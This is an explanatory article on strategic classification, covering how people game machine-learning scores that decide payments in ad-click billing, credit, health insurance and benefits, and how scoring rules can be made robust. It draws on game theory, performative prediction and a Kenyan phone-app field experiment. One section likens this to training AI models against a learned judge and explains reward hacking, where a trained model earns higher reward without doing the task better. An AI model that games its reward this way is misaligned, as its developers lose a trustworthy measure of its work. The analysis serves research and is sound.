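# What happens when money is settled by a machine learning score

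## How a model's score comes to decide a payment

Advertisers, lenders, insurers and governments use a statistical model's score to decide many payments. An operator fits the model to past data, gives it the information available about a new case, and pays, charges or refuses according to the score. People whose money depends on the score have a reason to find out what changes it. Economists have written about the consequences since at least the 1970s, and computer scientists now study them as strategic classification. A similar problem arises in training AI systems, where one model sets the reward for another model's answers.

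### From a click to a bill

Suppose a shop advertises through Google on other people's websites, and a visitor to a recipe site clicks the advertisement. Google checks for invalid traffic with a mixture of automated filters, machine learning and manual review, according to *About invalid traffic*, its help page for advertisers. The filters compare the traffic with normal patterns of human behaviour. If Google marks the click as invalid before the billing cycle closes, the shop pays nothing for it. If Google does so only after sending the invoice, it issues a credit "when appropriate and possible". Otherwise the shop pays, and most of the money goes to the owner of the recipe site. According to Google's *AdSense revenue share*, publishers keep about 68% of what advertisers spend on display ads bought through Google Ads. On a click that cost the shop a dollar, that would be 68 cents, but this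 is only an illustration, because Google pays publishers an effective price per thousand showings of an ad.

The filter is a scorer, meaning a model fitted to data whose output decides, gates or sizes a payment. The site owner is a participant, meaning a person or firm that receives more or pays less depending on the score. The shop wants to buy the attention of a possible customer, and that attention is the true quality of the click. For a lender, true quality is a repaid loan, and for a crop insurer it is a real harvest loss. The scorer does not observe any of these directly. It uses traces that usually accompany them, and a site owner can produce those traces without a possible customer's attention by sending a bot to click.

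### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means changing what the scorer sees without changing true quality, while improvement means raising the score by raising true quality. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of gaming. Pupils do better at school when their parents own many books, so a school could in theory use the number of books at home to select applicants. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads, which would raise the score without making the child a better pupil. In the paper, gaming refers only to methods that break no rule. The wider definition used here covers both the bot and the attic, because both change what the scorer sees without changing true quality.

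Whether people respond to a score by improving or by gaming it often depends on the direction of cause. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine an employer whose model favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more to get the job become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if skill only leads to contributions. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a scoring rule brings about as the average true quality after people have responded to it, minus the average before. A rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because the definition uses population averages, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many individuals game it.

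Paying down debt before applying for a loan is a harder case. An applicant can adjust credit utilisation, the share of a card limit in use. Someone who owes $3,000 on a limit of $5,000 has a utilisation of 60%. Paying off $2,000 lowers it to 20%, and so does persuading the bank to raise the limit to $15,000. The payment reduces the debt, so the borrower can presumably carry a new loan more easily, whereas the higher limit leaves the debt unchanged. Hu, Huang and Simonov (2020) make the same distinction in *Credit Score Doctors*, a study of first-time home buyers in the United States. They call behaviour prudent if it raises the score by improving credit quality, and strategic if it raises the score alone. But even a real repayment can be cosmetic. A borrower might clear the balance with a relative's money in the month of the application and run it up again afterwards. A score computed from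 one month's record cannot distinguish this borrower from one who has changed habits. Two newer American mortgage scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, cover 24 months of behaviour, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026).

Hu and colleagues found that among subprime buyers whose score had recently crossed into a higher band, 32.62% of credit accounts were delinquent one year after the purchase, compared with 24.37% among buyers who had stayed in the same band. They lean toward gaming as the explanation, but leave open the possibility that some people bought after their score had risen by chance, without having gamed it or become more creditworthy.

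A lender can also err in the other direction by treating all debt repayment as a trick. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical models assume people's responses to a scorer never improve their actual chance of a good outcome. When the same response can also raise that chance, the best cutoff in the paper's one-input model is never higher than the classical one and may be lower. A lender that makes the classical assumption may therefore set its cutoff too high and turn away people who have become safer borrowers.

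### Three links between score and money

A score can set the size of a payment, with each additional point adding a little more. In Medicare Advantage, the publicly funded American programme in which private health plans insure mostly older people, a plan receives a higher fee for a member whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. A score can instead determine whether a payment is made at all, as when the click filter marks a click billable or not. A score can also control access to something worth money, such as a visa or university place that requires passing a language test marked partly by software.

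How the score is linked to the payment affects who has a reason to game it. If the score sets the amount, everybody gains from a small improvement in their score. If it decides only whether a payment is made, the people who gain are those within reach of the cutoff. Hu and colleagues left buyers with scores below 450 or above 740 out of their main sample because manipulation would be too costly or of too little use to them. Gaming a cutoff tends to leave suspiciously many cases just above it, while gaming the amount shows up as a general drift in scores, which is easy to mistake for a real change in the population. When the prize is a visa or a university place, the organisation that runs the scorer may not bear the loss from a wrong result, and if it doesn't, it has less reason to look for gaming.

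In mortgage lending, a credit score can affect both whether a loan is made and what it costs. For many years the usual guideline in the American market was not to lend to borrowers with scores below 620. Above that line, the score still affected the price. Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 newspaper estimate that raising a score from 750 to 770 would save a borrower $13,366 in interest over the life of a $400,000 loan.

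### From a rainfall formula to a neural network

Scorers that settle payments differ greatly in complexity. The table orders them roughly from the simplest to the most complex.

| System | Form of the scorer | What the output does |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric insurance | A formula on rainfall, wind or satellite readings, fixed for the life of the contract | Gates or sizes the payout |
| Poverty scores | Points or regression weights for household traits | Gates benefits |
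| Medicare risk scores | Regression weights for age, sex and diagnoses | Sizes the plan's fee |
| Credit scores | Statistical scorecards fitted to repayment records; machine learning at some newer lenders | Gates and prices loans |
| Essay graders | Regression on measured features of a text, or a neural network | Gates university places and visas |
| Click and stream filters | Rules, machine learning and, lately, large language models | Gates billing and royalties |
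| Learned judges of AI answers | A neural network, usually a language model | Sizes a training reward |

Several of these are fitted formulas rather than modern machine learning. Once an analyst has estimated the weights of a poverty score, a clerk can apply them by hand. A rainfall index is simpler still, and its payout can differ from the farmer's real loss, a gap that insurers call basis risk. By contrast, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes digital lending products that collect data on how people use their phones and use machine learning to convert it into a credit score. Among the commercial systems, click filters use the most modern methods. *How we’re using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) reports that Google now uses language models to analyse app and web content, ad placements and user interactions.

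Simple formulas are worth studying alongside complex models because they create the same incentive, and because their rules are often public, so researchers can see exactly which input people changed. They are a poor guide to how a neural network may give high scores to odd inputs that none of its designers considered, because a formula with ten inputs gives people only ten things to change.

### Where a scorer can be gamed

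Some participants game a score by interfering with the sensor or the record, for example by using a bot to produce clicks or tampering with a rain gauge. Björkegren and colleagues cite pollution monitoring in China among the documented cases. Other participants change the behaviour being recorded. A phone user who wants a larger loan can send more text messages, which the log will record accurately.

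The people who supply the data can also distort it. In New York's high-school exit exams, markers raised the results, and in poverty surveys, households supply many of the answers. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey.

Finally, an advertiser who distrusts a bill can appeal by asking Google to investigate the past 60 days, and specialists then review the traffic by hand. They will not say whether a particular click counted as valid, because bad actors could use the answers to learn how detection works. People can therefore abuse an appeal procedure both to overturn a correct verdict and to collect information for later attempts. Withholding the answers also prevents an honest advertiser from checking the verdict on any single click. Secrecy is an incomplete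 defence, since details of a classifier may leak and outsiders can often infer them from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues note.

### Two measures of speed

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law doesn't cover how soon or how completely this happens.

The first measure of the speed of gaming is calendar time, which matters to an operator who is losing money. The second is the number of scored attempts participants needed before they found something that worked. The second is better for comparing systems, because they score at very different rates. A farmer with index insurance may see one payout decision per season, while *Click Fraud Detection* (Kitts, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports that Microsoft's advertising platform had to score roughly a billion events per hour.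 A scheme that took a month to work out might therefore represent one attempt or many millions.

*Credit Score Doctors* describes how one of its co-authors raised his own score. As a newcomer to the United States with a minimal credit score, he followed a real estate agent's advice and took out three one-month loans of $5,000 each, with an old car as collateral. His score rose by more than 140 points, to 745, after three attempts over a matter of months. The interest on the loans was his manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk it takes to change an input to the scorer. Advice like this reduces the number of attempts needed, and the agent had presumably seen the method work for others.

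A participant learns from an attempt only if they can see the result. Likewise, the operator can refit the scorer only after learning which cases were bad. A loan applicant learns the decision at once, while the lender may wait years to see a default.

### How developers train a model against a learned judge

Developers of AI models use scorers too. After a language model has learned to predict text, they train it further by having it answer many prompts and giving each answer a numerical reward. A program can check some answers, such as the result of a calculation. For the rest, developers often use a learned judge, a second model that takes the answer and returns a score. Some judges are networks fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, and others are general language models given written marking instructions. A training algorithm then adjusts the model being trained (papers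 call it the policy) to make answers with relatively high scores more probable and answers with low scores less so, and the cycle repeats with fresh answers. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving away from its starting behaviour. The algorithm then tries to maximise the average of the judge's score minus β × KL. Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original ones, and β sets the size of the penalty.

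In this arrangement the judge is the scorer, the trained model takes the participant's place, and the reward takes the place of money. The equivalent of gaming is reward hacking, where the trained model gets a higher reward without doing the task better. This can happen without any intention or knowledge of the judge. If some answers open with a confident summary, and the judge scores them higher whether or not they are correct, the algorithm will make that opening more common. At the start, reward hacking depends on exposure, which is how often the trained model produces a flawed pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A pattern that appears in one answer in 1,000 and gets past the judge half the time has an exposure of one in 2,000, or about 50 rewarded cases in 100,000 scored answers. A pattern that never appears can't be rewarded, even if the judge would have accepted it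 every time. Human participants can skip this stage because they can read the rule or hear about a trick from a neighbour before trying anything.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows if participants know the rule and face certain costs, but those costs have to be measured, for example in a field experiment. The researchers choose the rule and have a separate measure of true quality, so they can attribute a change in behaviour to the incentive. These experiments usually involve modest sums and short periods.

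Operators hold by far the most data but publish little of it. Bjorke's reported 40% reduction in invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad serving, for example, is based on Google's internal data, and Google has an interest in reassuring advertisers. Studies of payment data are more independent and can reveal gaming in the aggregate without identifying anyone who did it. But they have difficulty establishing motive, as with the home buyers who may only have been lucky. Court cases provide evidence of motive and method, often with dates and sums, but they overrepresent schemes that were large, clumsy or unlucky enough to end up in court.

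Experiments with learned judges have the most complete records, because researchers can keep every answer and score and mark the answers again with a better judge. These records still miss any gaming that the better judge also fails to detect. Undetected gaming is missing from all of these sources, so counts of detected gaming are best read as minimums, and participants may have found a trick before the date on which others first noticed it.

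## What theory predicts when people respond to a scoring rule

A payer who publishes a scoring rule, or can't stop it from leaking, has to allow for people's response when choosing it. Hardt and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds. The first player, Jury, publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts some cases and rejects others. The second, Contestant, sees the classifier and can then change the inputs, at a cost that both players know. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it makes a change only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of cases it classifies correctly, judged by their original inputs because the changes don't affect true quality.

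Jury can offset gaming by raising the cutoff, as the example of the unread books shows. Suppose that without gaming a school would do best to admit children whose homes hold more than 60 books. Suppose also that admission is worth 2 to a family and each extra book costs it 0.05 in the same units. A family will then buy at most 39 books, since 40 would use up the whole gain. If the school sets its cutoff at 100, families that started with 61 or more will reach it, the rest won't try, and the school will admit the same children as before. But many qualified families will have bought books they didn't want.

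If half the families can get books at half price, those families will buy up to 79. A cutoff of 100 then admits their children if the family started with at least 21 books, while the other families still need to start with 61, so no single cutoff is right for both groups.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier for separable costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the end state minus the value of the starting state, or zero if that is negative. Enlarging a book collection, for example, costs the difference in price between the larger collection and the smaller one. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to classifiers that are only locally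 optimal, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right. The gaming in that test followed their own model, so the result is weak evidence of how real spammers would have behaved.

### How far people move an input

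Many payments rise with the score instead of switching on at a cutoff. The simplest such rule is linear, with a score of a + b·x, where a is a constant, b the list of weights and x the list of inputs. Björkegren and colleagues combine this rule with quadratic manipulation costs, so that changing a single input by an amount d costs ½Cd². If each point of score is worth one dollar and b is now the weight on that input, the change earns bd. A further small increase in d earns b per unit and costs Cd per unit, so a participant stops where the two are equal, at d = b/C. With b = 2 and C = 4, the participant moves the input by half a unit, which earns an extra dollar and costs 50 cents.

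With several inputs, C becomes a matrix, and the same calculation moves behaviour from x to x + C⁻¹b. The diagonal of C holds the cost of moving each input alone. The other entries record whether moving one input makes another cheaper or dearer to move, as when a person who makes more calls also ends up sending more texts. (The KL penalty in the training of AI models has the same position in the formula as this cost.)

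Quadratic costs are partly a convenience. They make the first small change almost free, so everybody games at least a little.

### Why unequal costs do the damage

If everyone has the same C, everyone's inputs shift by C⁻¹b and every score rises by the same amount. The payer can subtract that amount from the constant a, which makes the scores as accurate as they were before anyone gamed them. The participants have still spent money and effort on gaming, and Björkegren and colleagues note that this waste can be large even when prediction is good.

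People usually differ, however, in how easily they can game a score. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) give each participant a natural action, what they would do if nobody were scoring them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. The payer cannot tell whether a high input comes from a high natural action or a talent for gaming, a problem called muddling. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. For instance, a search engine that relies heavily on a page's text will increasingly rank websites by their owners' skill at search optimisation.

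Muddling does less harm, or none, if the people who are better at gaming the score also tend to be of higher quality. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which the people the payer wanted to find could also manipulate more easily, and manipulation improved the predictions. A shopping site is unlikely to benefit in this way, because a seller unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews may also skimp on quality.

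### A worked example

Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and equals the single input x when nobody manipulates it. The payer wants a score as close as possible to true quality. Half the people cannot move the input, and the other half have C = ½ and move it by 2b. Gaming ability is unrelated to quality.

A person who cannot move the input gets a + bx, and a person who can gets a + bx + 2b². The average boost is b², so the best constant is a = −b². That leaves those who game b² too high and the others b² too low. The score also falls short of quality by (1−b)x, because a weight below 1 compresses real differences between people. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error is

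(1−b)² + b⁴.

Before anyone manipulates the input, a regression of quality on the input gives b = 1. A payer who uses this naive weight ends up with an error of 1.00, which is no better than giving everyone the same score.

The payer can now retrain by running the regression again on the manipulated data. The variance of the input has grown from 1 to 1 + b², so the new weight is 1/(1 + b²). With repeated retraining, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68 with an error of 0.318. The first refit overcorrects because it uses data gamed under a weight of 1, while the new weight of 0.5 provokes much less gaming.

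The strategy-robust rule uses the weight that minimises (1−b)² + b⁴, which is lower still at 0.59 and gives an error of 0.289. Both this weight and the settled weight of 0.68 come from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which explains why going below the settled weight reduces error. At 0.68 the payer is making the best possible use of the data, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm on that count. But it also reduces gaming, which makes the data appreciably more informative. At 0.59, underusing the input adds 0.031 to the error, while the error due to poor information falls from 0.318 to 0.258.

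This rule is hard to stick to. An analyst who refits the model on data gathered under a weight of 0.59 will find that the best weight is now 0.74, and raising it will look like an obvious improvement until people respond. Competition also makes it harder to keep the weight low. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a market with many lenders will tend toward the settled weight. Using the lower weight also reduces the error by only about 9% in this example. When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the strategy-robust weight is never more than about 21% below the settled one, though Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger if gaming ability and quality are negatively related.

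The result also depends on what the payer wants. A college might value the ability to prepare for a test because the same ability helps in later courses. If it values that ability enough, the best weight is higher than the settled one.

### Why retraining may not settle

Suppose the half who can game move the input by 6b instead of 2b. The error becomes (1−b)² + 9b⁴ and the refitted weight 1/(1 + 9b²). Retraining now never settles. The weight swings between about 0.87 and 0.13. When it is high, people game the input so much that the next regression gives it little weight. They then game it so little that it predicts well again, and the following regression raises the weight.

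| Rule | Weight if half move by 2b | Error | Weight if half move by 6b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 9.00 |
| Repeated retraining | settles at 0.68 | 0.318 | swings between 0.87 and 0.13 | 5.24 and 0.76 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.33 | 0.556 |

These errors are for a payer who uses the best constant at every step. A payer who also takes the constant from the previous round's data will have larger errors while the weights are changing.

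The weights swing instead of settling when the gaming half can move the input by more than 4b. In the 6b case, refitting at a weight of 0.40 would give 0.40 again, but each refit overshoots that weight by more than the last one did. The operator can reach 0.40 by moving only halfway from the current weight to the refitted one each time. The weights then go 1, 0.55, 0.41, 0.40 and stay there.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of this process, in which each rule produces its own distribution of inputs and outcomes. A rule is performatively stable if refitting it on the data it produces returns the same rule. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower error when each is measured on the data it produces. In the 2b example, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal.

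Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule under three conditions. The loss, which is the measure of error that fitting minimises, must be smooth. It must also be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with some minimum curvature everywhere. Finally, the population must not react too strongly to a small change in the rule. Under these conditions, the stable rule is also close to the optimal one. If any condition fails, retraining can fail to converge. In their simplest example, a forecaster predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

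They also simulated a bank that predicts default from the records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could adjust three of ten inputs, including their credit utilisation and their number of open credit lines. With repeated retraining, the bank's model stopped changing within a few rounds when the inputs were hard to adjust, but kept changing when they were easy to adjust. The credit data were real, but a formula generated the applicants' responses, so a lender cannot use the simulation to learn which case applies to it.

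Strong convexity usually doesn't hold for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces it with a condition on the network's predictions rather than its weights, and shows that retraining can still converge, or at least come close, if the population reacts mildly enough.

Keeping old data can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that convergence can improve when each refit draws on earlier rounds. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three inputs, one of them highly predictive and easy to fake. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 without manipulation and 3,961 with it. When each refit used only the latest round, the rule kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the easily faked input. When each refit used all previous rounds, the error fell to 626, then 8.4, then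 4.4, and after 1,000 refits it was 1.96, against 1.94 for the strategy-robust rule. The researchers chose this case to show how standard methods can fail, and they stress that retraining would take over a thousand announced rules to approach equilibrium. But the second refit had already removed more than 99% of the error added by manipulation, so for an operator who can refit every day, the slow improvement after that may matter less than the first two rounds.

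### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

Many operators would rather hide the rule than design it for public view. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that fits a strategy-robust classifier but keeps the details secret, while applicants work out an approximate version from the decisions they see around them. The paper defines the price of opacity as the firm's error rate under these conditions minus its error rate if it had published the rule, so a positive price means that secrecy raises the firm's error rate.

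Hiding the rule can backfire badly, because the firm sets a strategy-robust cutoff above the quality it actually requires, on the assumption that good applicants will know how far they need to move. In one of the paper's simulations, quality follows a bell curve around 0, applicants above 0 are good, and moving up by one unit costs 1. As in the original game, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the ideal cutoff is 2. If good applicants think it is 1.99, everyone between 0 and 1.99 moves to 1.99, and the firm rejects them all. Together with the few who were already between 1.99 and 2, they make up about 48% of the population. The price of opacity in this simulation was about 0.5 when each applicant had seen only a handful of decisions. It was still about 0.3 after roughly 100, even though applicants by then understood the rule almost perfectly.

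The effect was smaller in a simulation of how applicants would respond, based on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, secrecy led to the rejection of roughly half of the good applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule. A good applicant here means one whom Prosper's own risk score rated well, not one who repaid. In one simulated case, an applicant would have been approved on her real record, but nearly all her contacts on Prosper's social network had been denied loans, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and was turned down.

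Ghalme and colleagues' comparison is fair only if the firm has already raised its cutoff. A firm with a naive rule needs people not to respond to it, and secrecy may keep them from responding for a while. The price of opacity can also be negative for a strategy-robust rule, if applicants' mistakes happen to cancel the classifier's. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Cohen and colleagues found in 2024 that releasing partial information about a classifier can improve its accuracy when participants start with reasonable beliefs and update them.

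Muddling suggests that a scoring rule may harm the payer most when only some people know it. Suppose the weight is again the naive 1, everyone who knows the rule can move the input by 2, and people differ only in whether they know it. The error is 0 if nobody knows the rule, 0.36 if 10% know it, and 1.00 if half know it. If everybody knows it, the error is 0 again, because the constant absorbs the common shift. A leak therefore hurts the payer most when it reaches half of the people, and further publicity beyond that point reduces the error. In practice the error would not return to zero, because publishing the rule can't equalise people's costs of moving the input.

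### Rules that reward improvement

The models described so far assume that all effort is wasted. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with moving the field beyond this assumption. Their paper, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), imagines a student with a fixed amount of effort to spend and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score alone.

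An hour of cheating or copying raises a single score more than an hour of studying does. But if the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. The student will study as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

Changing the weights can't always get the student to study. Here, replacing one hour of studying takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in all, so studying is faster. If studying added only 1 point to each score, the replacement would take just 2/3 of an hour, and no grading scheme in which higher marks always help could get the student to spend all their time studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a scheme can do this exactly when no mix of other activities matches the scores from studying in less time. They also proved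 that if any such scheme can produce the desired mix of effort, some weighted sum of the scores can too.

A payer should therefore combine inputs that honest effort raises together but that a cheat has to game separately. Better food raises both a restaurant's ratings and its visits, while a cheat has to buy each one, so a review site can make cheating harder by ranking restaurants on both. To choose the right combination, the payer needs to know how much each kind of effort changes each input, which the model assumes it does.

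Participants need to know this too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models participants who may be mistaken about the classifier or about which efforts cause which results. A student who believes that only the test counts will cheat even if the teacher designed the scheme to make studying worthwhile.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) considers people who respond to a rule by really changing themselves. A strict rule makes sense in that setting because if it accepts only people who are almost certainly qualified, anyone who truly moves into the accepted range has almost certainly become qualified. If people were only gaming the rule, the same move would not show that they were qualified.

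Repeated scoring may also favour improvement over gaming. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) follows participants through an unlimited series of evaluations and compares those who never game with those who never improve. In its simulations, participants who never gamed did better than those who mixed gaming and improvement at random. A real improvement can carry over to the next evaluation, but a participant may have to repeat a cosmetic change each time.

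### How much depends on the assumptions

The strategy-robust rule requires an estimate of manipulation costs, and in the worked example it is much safer to overestimate how easily people can game than to underestimate it. If the payer believes that half the people can move the input by 2b, it will choose a weight of 0.59. If they can really move it by 6b, the error is 1.26, which is worse than ignoring the input. If the payer believes they can move it by 6b but they can only move it by 2b, the weight is 0.33 and the error is 0.46, compared with the 0.289 that was possible. Björkegren and colleagues also tested the effect of underestimating gaming, with estimated costs twice as high as the real ones and no allowance for links between inputs. The error rose from 1.94 to 10.8, still far below the 3,961 of ordinary regression, and two rounds of retraining reduced it to 2.5.

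Costs are hard to observe because people have no reason to report them. Björkegren and colleagues measured them by paying phone users in Kenya to change their habits, but few operators could pay people to commit fraud. The payer can also influence some costs. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as a way to make gaming more costly without changing the scoring rule.

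The basic models also assume that people understand the rule and respond perfectly. But some will miss opportunities, and others will spend money on changes that achieve nothing. If everyone underreacts to the same degree, the payer just has a smaller shift to correct. If some people understand the rule better than others, the effect is the same as if some were better at gaming it, and the data become less informative even when everyone's costs are identical.

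The models of retraining add an assumption about time. Perdomo and colleagues require the same rule to produce the same population whenever the payer uses it, so people must respond fully in each round and carry nothing over to the next. Slow responses can help. In the 6b example, if people move only halfway to their new best response before each refit, the swings die out, just as they do when the operator is cautious. But Björkegren and colleagues warn that when learning is slow or noisy, a rule may appear to work well and then fail suddenly. People also remember what they learned in earlier rounds. If an operator drops an input that participants have learned to fake and restores it a year later, they can start faking it at once, so data from the rule's first months will be a poor guide to its second run.

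## A field experiment that paid people to change a score

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how hard it was for phone users in Kenya to manipulate their behavior, and fitted a strategy-robust rule to the measurements. They then paid people according to either that rule or a standard one, to see which performed better once people could read it. They know of no earlier test of such a rule on real people with money at stake.

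### The app and its weekly challenges

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a behavioural research organisation in Nairobi, to build a phone app like the ones Kenya's digital lenders use. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 measures of how a person used the phone, including the number of calls and texts and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to a prediction of their income, intelligence or some other characteristic. The 1,557 participants were Kenyan adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the centre.

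Each participant answered a survey when they joined, which gave the researchers a separate record of most of these characteristics. A week of extra phone calls doesn't raise anybody's income, so any change people made to look richer was gaming. The experiment therefore tests gaming in isolation, but it provides no evidence about rules that encourage improvement.

Participants received a new challenge every Wednesday. It ran until the following Tuesday, and they received their money a day later. They had to accept a challenge before they saw its terms, so nobody could turn one down because of the rule behind it (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, appendix to the journal version, also called *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). A challenge could pay up to 250 shillings at first, and up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) from late October 2019.

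### What it costs to move a habit

For the first 19 weeks, participants received either a flat payment regardless of how they used their phones or a payment for one habit, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. A few challenges deducted money for a habit instead. The researchers chose the habit and the rate at random so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the payment rather than to differences between participants. They used each person's behaviour in the flat-payment weeks as a baseline.

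They used these responses to estimate C, the manipulation cost in the quadratic formula, for more than 60 habits. The table gives a few estimates and the weekly change the formula predicts for a typical person who earns one cent per unit.

| Habit | Estimated C | Predicted change for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
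| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Variation in texts sent from one weekday to another | 28.15 | 0.04 more |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | practically none |

Björkegren and colleagues conclude that outgoing communication is easier to change than incoming. Incoming calls were more than twice as hard to change as outgoing ones, as one might expect, since they depend on someone else's decision to ring. The difference for texts was very small, perhaps because people who send more texts also get more replies. Both kinds of text were much easier to change than calls, which cost more to make.

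Simple counts were also easier to change than measures of variability. To send more texts, a participant only has to keep texting, but to make the number vary between weekdays, they have to plan the week. The researchers report that average talk time was also easier to change than its standard deviation. But their estimate of the difficulty of changing average call length is so high that it is best read as a sign that people hardly responded, and the estimation method pushes weak responses towards zero.

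The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to such payments. One wrote that they would call a friend and leave the line open all day. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, so a payer who relies on intuition may protect the wrong inputs from manipulation.

The individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16, so the real effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The evidence that people responded to payments in general is much stronger. The response also grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to react less to deductions than to rewards.

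Participants differed widely in how easily they could change their behaviour. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier than others, but most of the variation had no such visible explanation. The habits that were easiest to change on average also had the largest differences between people. If a payer gives weight to an easily changed habit such as texting, the score therefore mixes more of people's gaming ability with what it is meant to measure.

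### Looking like a high earner

In the final eight weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as being a high earner, intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard or a strategy-robust rule, and also randomized whether the app disclosed it. People who were shown the rule got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders, so they could see what a change would earn. The others knew only the characteristic and the maximum reward.

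The standard rule was a LASSO regression, which drops the less useful inputs. Both kinds of rule used at most three inputs, partly so the formula would fit on a small screen. For income, the standard rule started at about 300 shillings, added 0.63 for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule reduced the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 and ignored texts received. It added a deduction of 0.12 for evening texts, which are a little harder for people to change, and kept most of the weight on calls.

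These rates gave people little reason to change their behavior, since ten extra calls earned about six US cents. Participants who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts than in ordinary weeks, which would have earned them roughly 15 cents under the standard rule. Those who didn't see it made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

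Across all the characteristics, about 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction that paid when people could see the rule, compared with 38.5% when they couldn't. People who saw the rule thus tended to change their behavior in the right direction in their first week, without trial and error. The others had to guess, and they guessed wrong more often than right. They couldn't correct themselves during the challenge, because their first feedback on the hidden rule was the payment at the end.

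### The price of disclosure

Björkegren and colleagues measured performance as the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid a person and what it would have paid based on the person's true characteristics. They used the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight. The results, averaged over all characteristics, were as follows.

| Situation | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
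|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Measured, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Expected from manipulation costs, rule disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

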